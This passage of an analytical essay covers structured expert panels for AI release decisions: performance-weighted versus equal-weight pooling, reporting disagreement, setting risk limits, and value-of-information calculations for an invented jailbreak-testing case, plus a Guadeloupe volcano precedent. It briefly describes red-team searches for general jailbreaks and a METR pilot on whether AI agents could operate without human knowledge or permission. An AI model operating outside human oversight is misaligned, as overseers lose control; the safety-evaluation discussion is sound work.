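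In the invented example, the facilitator announced performance weights with a cut-off of 0.05 before the panel started, so the panel's figure is 17%. The announcement should also specify what happens if nobody passes the cut-off (equal weights are the obvious fallback) and whether the facilitator will publish the results of other rules. Publishing them is a good idea as long as the report specifies which figure counts. Here the equal-weight figure of 14% would reassure the committee that the panel's answer does not depend on ten test questions.

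### The dispute over performance weights

Performance weights take time and cause resentment, so they need to beat the ordinary average by enough to justify the trouble. Early evidence seemed to favor them overwhelmingly. In 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the performance-weighted pool scored higher than the equal-weight pool on the product of calibration and information, and the typical ratio of their scores was 3.4.

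*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out a flaw in that comparison as made in Cooke and Goossens' 2008 tests. The analysts scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, with the same formula, so a good score doesn't show that the weights would work well on other questions.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether performance weights reward honest reporting, and how they perform on questions that weren't used to set them. He compared equal weighting to an index fund, which professional stock pickers never seem able to beat. To test the weights on new questions, he removed one question from a study, calculated the weights from the rest, used them to predict the missing answer, and repeated this for every question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he tried. If the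 two were equally good, a result at least that favourable to performance weights would come up about one time in five.

Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's figures and found them correct, but argued that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. An example that Colson and Cooke use shows the bias. One expert says that a coin will land heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and it lands heads on five tosses out of ten. Both fit the data equally badly, so they get equal weight and their pooled forecast is 50%, which is right. If one of the tails is removed, the remaining five heads and four tails favour the first expert by four to one, so the pooled forecast moves to 68% heads and gives only 32% to the tail it is meant to predict. Removing a head shifts the forecast towards tails in the same way. Over all ten tosses, the pool looks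 about a hundred times worse than it is.

Cooke instead took the 13 usable studies with at least 16 test questions and split each set of questions in half. He set the weights on one half, scored them on the other, and then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. He gave the probability of this happening by chance as 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. For 20 or more it is 0.0047, which is still small, though the calculation treats the two comparisons from each study as independent, which is not quite true.

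Both tests are forms of cross-validation, which means hiding some of the questions, setting the weights using the others, and checking the result on the hidden ones. This is difficult because a study has few questions to divide. If the facilitator in the invented case hid five of the ten, the other five would hardly distinguish A from C. If the facilitator hid only one, they would learn almost nothing from the check.

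A 2014 paper by Eggstaff and colleagues took 62 studies and tried every possible division of each study's questions into one set for weighting the experts and another for testing the weights, instead of choosing a single division. A study with ten questions has 1,022 such divisions. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 45 of the 62 studies. The median of the performance-weighted pool was also closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of some 75 million predictions, though these predictions reuse the same few hundred questions many times.

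Eggstaff and colleagues split the largest studies into parts and counted each part as a study, although the parts had the same experts. Colson and Cooke removed these split studies, along with studies that were also in their own collection, and 31 of the remaining 40 favoured performance weights. Other researchers who wrote their own programs got less favourable results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies and later none across 40, but Colson and Cooke report large differences between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

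Colson and Cooke compromised by hiding a fifth of the questions in each of their 33 studies. With ten questions, the analyst hides two, sets the weights on the other eight, repeats this for all 45 possible pairs, and averages the scores. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the collection to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42, which would happen by luck about twice in ten million times.

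The size of the advantage is less impressive than the number of wins. In the 33 studies, the performance-weighted pool typically scored 3.4 times as high as the equal-weight pool, but only 1.4 times as high on hidden questions. The ratio on hidden questions ranged widely, from 7.5 in one study to less than half in another. Performance weighting helped most when the panel included at least one very well-calibrated expert.

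The performance-weighted pool's advantage also came entirely from its narrower ranges. On hidden questions in the 49 studies, it was less well calibrated than the equal-weight pool, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54. Both scores are close to the 0.5 that perfect calibration would average, and the gap is tiny compared with the differences between individual experts. With only two hidden questions, the calibration score can hardly distinguish a good pool from a poor one, so the information score, which rewards narrower ranges, probably decides many of these comparisons.

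A range half as wide is a great help to a reviewer estimating next year's food poisoning cases. A committee applying a release limit, which asks whether the chance of exceeding 5% is below 10%, mainly needs the upper tail to be right, and the two pools are about equally trustworthy there.

The largest single application produced similar results under worse conditions. For the World Health Organization, 72 experts around the world judged how people catch food-borne diseases, in 134 overlapping panels. They worked online, and none had used the method before. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) reports that only four of the 72 scored above 0.05 on calibration. Performance weights beat equal weights in only 69% of the 112 distinct panels, even though the analysts used the same questions to set and test the weights. The comparable figure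 in the professional studies was 97%.

Equal weights greatly improved the calibration of these panels, because the average of many overconfident people who err in different directions is much less overconfident than any one of them. But the pooled estimates were less precise, with the average information score falling from 1.56 for individual experts to about 0.5 for the equal-weight pools. Performance weights brought it back up to 1.14. Experts with narrower ranges also tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.40), so a facilitator should never give more weight to the reviewers who sound most sure. An AI developer's panel of untrained reviewers meeting online at short notice is likely to resemble the WHO panels more than the carefully run professional ones.

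Bolger and Rowe, who argue that test questions mainly measure skill with probabilities, concluded in 2015 that weighting experts unequally was unlikely to bring significant benefits. Their main reason was that nobody has a reliable way to measure how much an expert knows about the subject. Cross-validation partly answers this objection by showing that experts who do well on some test questions tend to do well on others, which would not happen if the scores were noise. It cannot show that they also do well on the question the panel was set up to answer, and Cooke and colleagues concede that the results might not extend that far.

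Cooke and colleagues also reply with their experiment, in which they randomly shuffled answers among panel members. Shuffling does not change the equal-weight pool, so they reason that anyone who thinks equal weights are just as good must believe that luck alone explains the differences between experts, and the experiment refuted that belief. This inference is doubtful, because experts can differ in lasting ways while ten questions measure the differences so roughly that the weights do more harm than good. Economists have seen this when combining forecasts of growth and inflation, where a simple average often beats weights that are optimal in theory, largely because of errors in estimating the weights.

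The weights can change a lot when the test questions change. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with three questions left out, in all 560 possible ways. Eight experts got some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights. Calleo recalculated the weights in 45 published studies, assuming that the test questions were moderately linked. In 29% to 44% of the studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts.

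*Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compared methods on the 45 older Delft studies using the log score instead of Cooke's formula. The log score depends on how much probability a forecast placed near the true value. The paper's method of merging experts' distributions had a 99.9% probability of being better on average than equal weights, but only a 66% probability of being better than the classical model. This suggests, but does not prove, that the classical model's advantage over equal weights is not just a product of the formula Cooke chose to measure it.

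For a panel on safeguards, performance weights are worth using if the facilitator has found about ten good test questions and at least one or two reviewers pass the cut-off. Otherwise, equal weights are safer. Colson and Cooke suggest a check any panel could run, which is to cross-validate its test questions and use equal weights if the performance weights fail on the held-out ones. The facilitator would also have to announce this check in advance, so that nobody can decide whether to apply it after seeing the answer.

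### When reviewers hold rival models of the world

All five rules combine the reviewers' answers into one figure, but sometimes the answers shouldn't be combined. In another invented case, ten reviewers estimate the share of prohibited requests that outsiders will get a model to answer. Five think that attackers always share what works and that repairs come too late, and each gives 10%, 14% and 20% as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The other five think that account monitoring stops attackers before they learn anything, and each gives 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

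The mean of the pooled distribution is about 8%, a value no reviewer considers likely. The optimists see only a 5% chance of anything above 2%, and the pessimists see only a 5% chance of anything below 10%. The linear pool shows this split as two humps with almost nothing between them, but its mean falls in the gap. Averaging quantiles is worse, because it produces a single smooth hump from 5.25% to 11% and removes any sign that there were two camps.

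An average like this can also lead to a bad decision. A company given a failure rate of 8% might add some extra monitoring and release the model. That monitoring would be wasted if the optimists are right and far from enough if the pessimists are.

David Keith, who studies energy and climate policy, argued in 1996 that combining experts is rarely appropriate in such disputes, because the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. When experts disagree about how the world works, their errors don't cancel as those of several thermometers in the same room would. At most one camp's model is right, and adding members to the other camp does not make it less right. The result also depends on who was invited. Suppose one camp puts the chance of some disaster at 50% and the other puts it at 0.01%. Given the same evidence, a panel with seven members of the first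 camp and three of the second would report an average of 35%, and a panel with three of the first and seven of the second would report 15%.

In a 2014 article, Granger Morgan, an engineer who ran many expert studies for American policymakers, advised analysts to run the whole analysis separately with each expert's judgments and see whether the decision changes. They don't need to combine the judgments if the decision stays the same, but if it changes, the decision-maker should know which disagreement it depends on.

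The best reply is that somebody always combines the estimates in the end. A committee given two incompatible sets of figures must still release the model or hold it back, and it will weigh the camps informally, without written rules or any check on bias. A pooled probability is also meaningful to someone who can't tell which camp is right. In the two-humped example, the pooled chance of a share above 5% is about 50%, which is roughly what such a person should believe.

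Two panels with the same pooled estimate of 50% can call for quite different next steps. If ten reviewers each said 50%, they would all be unsure, and only more evidence about everything would help. But when five are nearly certain of failure and five nearly certain of success, one good experiment on whether monitoring stops attackers could bring the pooled figure close to 0% or 100%.

A panel should usually publish the pooled figure, but never on its own, and should withhold it when the reviewers' estimates hardly overlap. The facilitator can set a test in advance, for example that the pooled median must lie within the 5% to 95% ranges of most reviewers. In the example with two camps, any central value between 2% and 10% fails. For reviewers A, B and C, the performance-weighted median is about 2%, which is well inside A's and B's ranges and at the very top of C's. It passes, so a single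 figure is still meaningful despite their disagreement.

### Reporting the disagreement

Panels that settle their text by agreement are tempted to leave disagreement out. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members and a mandate to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel's first report for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus" and noting only that "no member endorses every point". They argue that forty experts from different fields and regions should be expected to disagree, and that showing this disagreement is much of the reason for having an independent panel.

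Most of their article concerns the panel's independence from governments and industry, and they do not identify particular disputes that the report left out. That makes it hard to judge how much disagreement the report smoothed over, and a reader of the report would have the same trouble. A statement that no member endorses every point could be true if forty people had minor objections to the wording, or if ten thought the main conclusion was wrong.

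Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. They also want it to set out competing views when members disagree, with the basis for each and the strength of the evidence. They have some stake in this, since one of them, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. But the proposals are sensible, and structured judgment already produces most of the material, including probabilities that the panel can publish.

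Other fields have seen the same smoothing. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, observes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents such as risk assessment reports suggest. Its procedure kept views held by only one or a few people, such as the ethical argument for restricting the chemicals before there was full proof that they were toxic. The experts also complained that they could not answer "I don't know" or "outside my expertise" and had to choose "very low confidence" instead. A facilitator should allow both answers, because a reluctant guess on a chart looks like a real minority view.

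For the invented panel, the report to the committee starts with a chart with one horizontal line per reviewer, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, with a mark at the median. Beside each line is the reviewer's chance of exceeding the 5% threshold, and the pooled distribution is underneath. A note beside the pooled 17% explains that two of the three reviewers' own estimates are over the committee's limit and the third is far below it. The chart includes C, whose weight is zero, because the committee should see what the scoring left out.

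The committee can see from the spread that the reviewers disagree, but not what they disagree about. To find out, the facilitator looks for the assumption that divides them and asks everyone for one estimate if it holds and another if it doesn't. A and C had argued over whether one trick would work on many requests and whether any such trick would get past the filters. The facilitator therefore defines a "general jailbreak" as a single method that gets the model to answer at least ten of the 400 requests, and asks each reviewer for three more probabilities.

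| | Chance that testers find a general jailbreak | Chance of more than 5% if they do | Chance of more than 5% if they don't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 56% | 4% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 52% | 2% | 12% |
| C | 2% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

A's overall figure, for example, is 0.5 × 56 + 0.5 × 4, or 30%. The reviewers agree fairly well about what would follow from a general jailbreak, but their estimates of the probability that the testers will find one differ by a factor of 25.

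The facilitator can then show the result under each side's assumption. If everyone accepted A's 50% chance of a general jailbreak but kept their other answers, their overall figures would be 30%, 27% and 20%, all above the limit. If everyone accepted C's 2%, the figures would be 5%, 3% and 1%, all below it. These two sets of figures are more useful to the committee than the pooled 17%, because they narrow the dispute from safeguards in general to the chance of a general jailbreak, which the developer can pay people to attempt before release.

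## From the panel's estimate to a release decision

In the invented case, the panel puts the chance that the safeguards fail, meaning that more than 5% of the sealed requests succeed, at 17%. The release committee's limit is 10%, so the committee holds the model back. It decides quickly because it set the limit before the panel met, without input from any reviewer.

### Keeping the estimate and the limit apart

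A reviewer's estimate of the chance of failure can be right or wrong, but the limit is a choice about how much danger to accept in return for what the model offers. Someone who sets both can reach any conclusion they like. Suppose a reviewer thinks the chance of failure is 17% but wants the model released. If the reviewer also sets the limit, they can propose 20%. If the committee has already fixed the limit at 10%, the reviewer has to understate the risk to get the model released, and the 90-day result may later count against them. A reviewer who wants to stop a model can do the reverse, accepting an estimate of 8% and proposing a limit of 5%. People can do this without meaning to, because a limit chosen after seeing the estimate feels reasonable when it gives the answer they hoped for.

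Standard risk management separates estimating a risk from deciding how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that an organisation usually sets its criteria for acceptable risk first, then estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, and then compares the estimate with the criteria. The paper adds that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't fit these established frameworks. Touzet and colleagues propose that regulators apply the limit on acceptable risk and that independent experts audit developers' risk models. They decline to suggest a limit themselves because they regard it as a subjective question that calls for democratic deliberation.

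The panel's estimate can never be completely separated from the committee's decision. If reviewers know that the limit is 10%, they know that estimates of 9% and 11% will have very different consequences, and some will adjust their answers to influence the decision. The committee could give its limit to the facilitator in a sealed envelope, to be opened after the second round of estimates. The question put to reviewers also contains a value judgement, because somebody had to decide that 20 successful requests out of 400 are acceptable and 21 are too many. The committee should make that choice too. Reviewers can still tell the committee what each level of failure would mean in practice before it sets the limit, because an uninformed limit would be no better than one chosen to suit the result.

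### Who should set the limit, and on what basis

A company committee that sets its own limit is using the arrangement that experts liked least in a 2025 survey. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings from 166 of the 379 experts in government, business, universities and civil society who were invited to take part in autumn 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Letting AI companies alone set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest score in the survey. Letting governments alone set them averaged −0.42, and having panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected set them averaged 1.08.

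The experts gave much less guidance on how to choose the figure. They agreed about equally that risk thresholds should be based on expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other dangerous industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about basing them on the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving (−0.02). They agreed more strongly (0.82) that other industries' thresholds may not apply to AI.

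They were also unsure how many thresholds there should be. They rejected a single risk threshold (−0.67), were neutral about two tiers (0.02) and gave only limited support to more than two (0.50). They did support a threshold above which the risk is unacceptable (1.25) and one below which no further safeguards are necessary (0.91). They also supported requiring a company to keep reducing risks between the two unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90), a principle safety engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable".

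Participants agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions to deploy a model (average 1.22). Their average response on whether crossing a threshold should automatically block release was 0.00, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to doubts about current methods of estimating risk. Support for quantitative or semi-quantitative thresholds was moderate, averaging 0.62, and 32% of those who answered were neutral, the largest neutral share for any statement.

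These are opinions about what arrangement would be good, and they predate the incidents of 2026. Schuett and colleagues also concede that they never asked whether thresholds are the right tool, so the survey may have implied that they are. The finding on who should set limits still seems fairly safe, because the experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under a threshold (1.44).

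### Three decision rules

Suppose the invented committee has also assigned values to the outcomes. Releasing the model brings a benefit of 10 units, and if the safeguards fail, the release also causes a loss of 100 units. Holding the model back is worth zero. The committee could then decide by any of three rules.

The first rule caps the chance of failure at 10%. The committee can set the cap without assigning a value to harm, and anyone can check whether the committee followed it. But the rule counts a failure rate of 6% and one of 40% as the same event, and it ignores the model's benefits, however large.

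The second rule compares the expected loss with the expected benefit:

value of release = benefit − chance of failure × loss

The expected value of release is 10 − 0.17 × 100 = −7, so the committee holds the model back. Release breaks even when the chance of failure equals the benefit divided by the loss. That is 10 / 100, or 10%, so the committee's cap is consistent with the values it assigned to the benefit and the loss. If the loss were 1,000 units, the matching cap would be 1%.

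The third rule applies the cap to the estimate of the most pessimistic reviewer whose record on the test questions earned some weight. That reviewer is A, at 30%, so the committee again holds back the model.

All three rules give the same answer here, but their answers differ when the figures change. In the middle column below, the developer has repaired its filters and the panel has made new estimates. In the last column, the model is three times as useful.

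| Rule | Original figures | After repairs (A says 14%, B says 5%) | Original estimates, benefit of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled chance below 10% | 17%: hold | 7.6%: release | 17%: hold |
| Expected benefit above expected loss | −7: hold | +2.4: release | +13: release |
| Worst credible reviewer below 10% | 30%: hold | 14%: hold | 30%: hold |

The comparison of benefit and loss depends on whose losses the company counts. The benefit of a release goes largely to the company and its customers, but other people bear much of the loss. If the company counted only half of the 100 units of loss, release would be worth 10 − 0.17 × 50, or +1.5, and the same estimate would then favor release.

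Expected loss is also a poor guide to catastrophes. A 10% chance of losing 100 units and a 0.1% chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected loss, but recovery from the second may be impossible. Other industries deal with this by combining fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the remaining risks. Touzet and colleagues found this combination in nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines.

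Following the most pessimistic credible reviewer makes sense when a failure would be irreversible and delay does little harm. The main defect of this rule is that it becomes stricter as the panel grows. If a model is safe enough, and each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly giving an estimate above the limit, a panel of three would block the model 27% of the time and a panel of ten would block it 65% of the time. A developer subject to this rule would therefore want the smallest possible panel. The rule also gives one person a veto, which tempts that person to exaggerate and leaves everyone else's estimate with little effect on the decision. Using the second-highest estimate on a panel of ten would ease both problems.

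For most releases, the committee would do best to combine the first two rules. It can work out benefit and loss before the panel meets, use them to set a cap, and then apply the cap without reopening the argument about values.

### What another test is worth

Instead of releasing the model today or holding it for good, the committee can pay for more testing, and the same figures set a limit on how much that is worth. Suppose a perfect test could show for certain whether the safeguards will fail. There is an 83% chance that it would show they will work, in which case the committee would release the model and gain 10 units. Otherwise it would hold the model and gain nothing. The perfect test is therefore worth 0.83 × 10, or 8.3 units. No real test can be worth more, so if the fees and delay would together lose the committee 9 units, it can turn the test down without asking how good it is.

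Real tests are sometimes wrong. The reviewers disagreed mainly about whether outsiders will find a general jailbreak, so the obvious test is to pay a skilled team to look for one for a month. The table compares a strong team with a weak one, both of which raise a false alarm 10% of the time, for example by finding a trick that the developer can easily fix.

| Test | Chance of finding a jailbreak if the safeguards would fail | Chance of failure after the team finds nothing | Value of the test |
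|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | 100% | 0% | 8.3 |
| Strong team | 80% | 4.4% | 4.4 |
| Weak team | 40% | 12% | 0 |

With the strong team, there is a 74.7% chance that the safeguards are sound and the team finds nothing (0.83 × 0.9), and a 3.4% chance that they are faulty and the team misses it (0.17 × 0.2). The committee releases the model in both cases. It gains 10 units in the first and loses 90 in the second, where the benefit offsets a tenth of the loss. The expected gain is 0.747 × 10 − 0.034 × 90, or 4.4 units.

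The weak team's test provides information, but it is worth nothing because no result could change the committee's decision. If the team finds nothing, the chance of failure falls from 17% to 12%, which is still above the break-even point of 10%, so the committee holds the model. If the team finds a jailbreak, the committee also holds the model. With these figures, a team has to catch more than about half of the faulty safeguards before its test could change the decision. A developer could easily spend a month on reassuring tests that fall short of this, so the committee should ask before any test begins which result would change its mind.

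Reviewers will also disagree about whether to test at all. Perfect information is worth 7 units under A's estimate and 8.8 under B's. It is worth only 0.9 under C's, since C thinks the model is almost certainly fine and would release it today. Information is worth most to someone close to the break-even point, so a colleague who calls further testing a waste of time may have a different estimate rather than being careless.

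Releasing the model to a few customers first is another kind of test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists widening access in steps, with careful monitoring, among its possible safeguards. Suppose the invented developer gives the model to a tenth of its customers for 90 days. If the benefit and the loss both shrink to a tenth, this stage is worth 1 − 0.17 × 10, or −0.7. Afterwards the committee knows whether the safeguards held, and the developer has an 83% chance of gaining the remaining 9 units of benefit. The whole plan is worth about 6.8, more than the strong team's test.

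The loss shrinks to a tenth only if harm grows in proportion to the number of customers. That is roughly true of petty fraud but not of a dangerous pathogen, where one customer with the right request could do all the damage. If the first tenth of customers could cause the full loss of 100, the staged plan would be worth −8.5, which is worse than releasing the model to everyone at once. A staged release works well for learning about common misuse but very poorly for learning about rare catastrophes.

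### Where a panel would fit in current procedures

A panel's estimate could enter OpenAI's existing release process as independent expert opinion. Under the Preparedness Framework, staff compile a Safeguards Report before deploying a very capable model. The report covers the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well they work, and an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the report and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. It may also seek independent expert opinion.

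On paper, this procedure separates advice from decision. The group assesses the remaining risk, and OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person the chief executive names, decides whether to accept it. But the group must also judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which means applying a limit that nobody has stated as a number. The group also isn't independent of the leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it. A board committee can review the leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it.

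The framework comes closest to giving a number when it requires staff to identify, for each safeguard, a way to measure how well it works and a threshold it has to reach. The 5% in the invented case is a threshold of this kind. OpenAI doesn't say how high such thresholds should be or ask anyone to estimate how likely a safeguard is to miss one.

The framework is also out of date. Much of the text dates back to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version it announced in August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the old thresholds when it reported that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In November OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model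 moves to the next stage. A panel could score the claims in a safety case, as Barrett and colleagues tried to do.

A panel could also contribute under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they are following the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to model the systemic risks of their most capable models and judge whether those risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the code and a similar Californian law. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so both frameworks apply.

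In the newer document, OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It does not say how it arrives at the probabilities. Elsewhere it says it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable" using tiers that describe in words what a model can do. For example, a model in the middle tier for biology can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a "holistic judgment". OpenAI evidently does not think the code requires a numerical estimate from experts.

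The company does promise to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and to name foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. Reviewers' conditional estimates would suit this record. For example, B's chance of failure is 12% overall but 52% if outsiders find a general jailbreak, so finding one would be an obvious reason to review the release again. The question to the panel would have to specify the harm, though. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the governance framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

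Anthropic's risk reports would gain the most from a panel, because the company has already tried to use expert judgment. A scored panel could replace the staff survey that METR criticised, and would give the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer a probability instead of the February report's "very low". Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left the verdict on the safety case to a corporate governance body, which could ask a panel for probabilities before meeting.

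As the companies describe them, none of these procedures appears to require or forbid collecting numerical estimates from experts by a set method. A company that wanted a panel could start with its next model, without waiting for a regulator or changing its policy.

### Objections to deciding by number

A panel with three reviewers and ten test questions cannot distinguish a 17% chance from a 14% chance, so a committee that compares 17% with a 10% limit may be relying on precision the estimate doesn't have. This objection is strong in the invented case, because different ways of pooling the estimates gave results from 6% to 17%. The usual reply, which is correct, is that "low risk" is no more precise than 17% and only makes the imprecision harder to see. But this doesn't tell the committee what to do when the estimate is near the limit.

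Two limits would handle this better than one, and the surveyed experts also disagreed with having only one. The committee could announce that it will release a model if the pooled chance of failure is below 5% and refuse if it is above 25%. In between, it would hold the model until it had a test that could change the decision. The invented model, at 17%, would go to the strong team. If the team found nothing, the chance of failure would fall to 4.4% and the committee would release the model. Schuett and colleagues' participants also favoured this response. Of all the statements in the survey, they agreed third most strongly (1.49) that a company should examine a system further before deploying it if it exceeds a risk threshold.

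A company could also choose a panel that is likely to agree with it, even if the reviewers are honest, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows. In a pilot, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Any of the four could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and each could remove such information from the report. METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected its judgment calls. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and had more editorial independence than in earlier reviews, but it wants clearer disclosure standards in future.

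The silent exit is the most worrying of these arrangements for a panel. Suppose that one panel in five would, by chance, put a particular model under the limit. A company that commissions three panels and publishes only the most favorable result then has a 49% chance of a pass. Scoring the reviewers would not prevent this, because they could all be honest and well calibrated. The remedy is to make the company register each panel with an outside body before it meets, so that outsiders can see when a result is missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

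Executives are most likely to object that a panel would cause delay. OpenAI admitted in November that its new safety requirements slow its releases, and in August it paused some training for two weeks. A panel need not add much delay, because the facilitator can write the questions and score the reviewers while the developer is still training the model, leaving only the two rounds of estimates for the end. A panel also costs little compared with what companies already spend on safeguards. The Next Web reported, for example, that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

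Commercial pressure does more damage when it changes the figures, most obviously after a rival's release. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that its own safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. This is sound insofar as the second release doesn't cause harm that would happen anyway. But if the invented committee decided that 60 of the 100 units of loss would now occur regardless, release would be worth 10 − 0.17 × 40, or +3.2, and the committee would release the model without improving its safeguards. The 60 decides the outcome and is an estimate like any other, so it should come from the panel and not from executives watching the rival's sales.

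The last objection is that a number lets executives avoid responsibility. If the model causes harm, they can say that the panel put the risk at 8% and they followed the procedure. The division of labour is meant to prevent this, because the panel never says that 8% is acceptable. The person who accepts the risk should sign a sentence such as "I accept an 8% chance that more than 5% of these requests will succeed", and record the limit, when they set it and why. They may overrule the panel, but must give their reasons in writing. An executive who signs a statement that the safeguards are "sufficient" takes on much less responsibility, since hardly any later event could prove that statement wrong.

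Numerical estimates also make it possible to check the record of the people who rely on them. If a committee released ten models, each with an estimated 8% chance of failure, it should expect about one failure. If the estimates were sound and the failures independent, the chance of three or more would be only about 4%. After a third failure, the board would have reason to ask whether the panel had been too optimistic and why the committee kept trusting it.

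## What the record on volcanoes and nuclear plants shows, and whether it carries over

A release committee about to act on its panel's 17% might look for precedents in volcanology and nuclear engineering. Volcanologists and nuclear engineers have long used structured judgment to assess dangers that could kill many people. Both groups adopted stricter methods after experts had disagreed badly in public.

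### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began having unusually many earthquakes in July 1975, and by the next spring there were more than 40 times as many as normal. In May 1976 the French president visited and asked for a policy of zero risk. On 8 July the volcano exploded, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order.

Scientists disagreed about the cause. Heat from below might have turned groundwater to steam, causing a "phreatic" eruption, which usually does limited damage. But if fresh magma was rising, the volcano might erupt like Montagne Pelée on Martinique, which killed about 28,000 people in 1902. Haroun Tazieff, who ran France's volcano observatories, saw no sign of magma and left for Ecuador in late July.

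On 10 August his stand-in, John Tomblin, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50% chance of a large eruption, or 12.5% overall. Two days later analysts reported that 40% of the ash was fresh volcanic glass, a sign of new magma. On 15 August Tomblin and two colleagues told the prefect, the senior French official on the island, that the danger zone had to be evacuated, and about 73,000 people left. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

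These figures come from the timeline in *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014). Tomblin's 12.5% and the prefect's 99.99% describe slightly different events, but no evidence gathered in those six days could justify the change. The 12.5% was already reason enough to move people, since an eruption like Pelée's could have killed tens of thousands. If nothing happens, an official can defend having evacuated on a one-in-eight chance, but will look foolish for having claimed near certainty.

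The report of fresh glass was wrong. In September the American laboratory at Los Alamos found no fresh glass in the ash from the July explosion, and geologists later traced the reported glass to deposits from an eruption in about 1530. By then Tazieff had returned and was attacking his colleagues in the press. He accepted the evacuation as a precaution but denied that a catastrophe was near. He lost his post that autumn. In November an international commission endorsed the August evacuation and advised that people could go home.

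Nobody died, but the 1976 evacuation cost about $342 million, or some 60% of Guadeloupe's yearly output. In *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)*, Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues (2015) report that many islanders still think officials exaggerated the danger for political reasons.

Hincks and colleagues wanted to know what a structured panel might have told the prefect. In 2007 seven volcanologists gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates for 62 items, such as how likely the ground was to deform if magma had entered at depth. The organisers weighted the experts equally because the group was small and its members had different specialities. A computer model then combined the estimates with the observations available on 31 August 1976. It gave a 50% chance of no eruption in the next three months and about a 40% chance of a magmatic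 eruption or blast.

Hincks and colleagues conclude that the model's estimates would have supported the evacuation, which seems right. But this is a weak test of the method, because the seven experts knew how the crisis had ended and could not forget what volcanologists had learned since. The model must also have given only about 10% to the remaining possibility, a phreatic (steam-driven) eruption, which is what followed, with nine more steam explosions by 10 November.

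The commission settled whether people could return, but not what had happened underground. Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues called the crisis "a still-born magmatic eruption", in which magma moved but never reached the surface, in their 1983 paper *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)*. Other researchers think minerals sealed the groundwater in until the pressure broke the rock.

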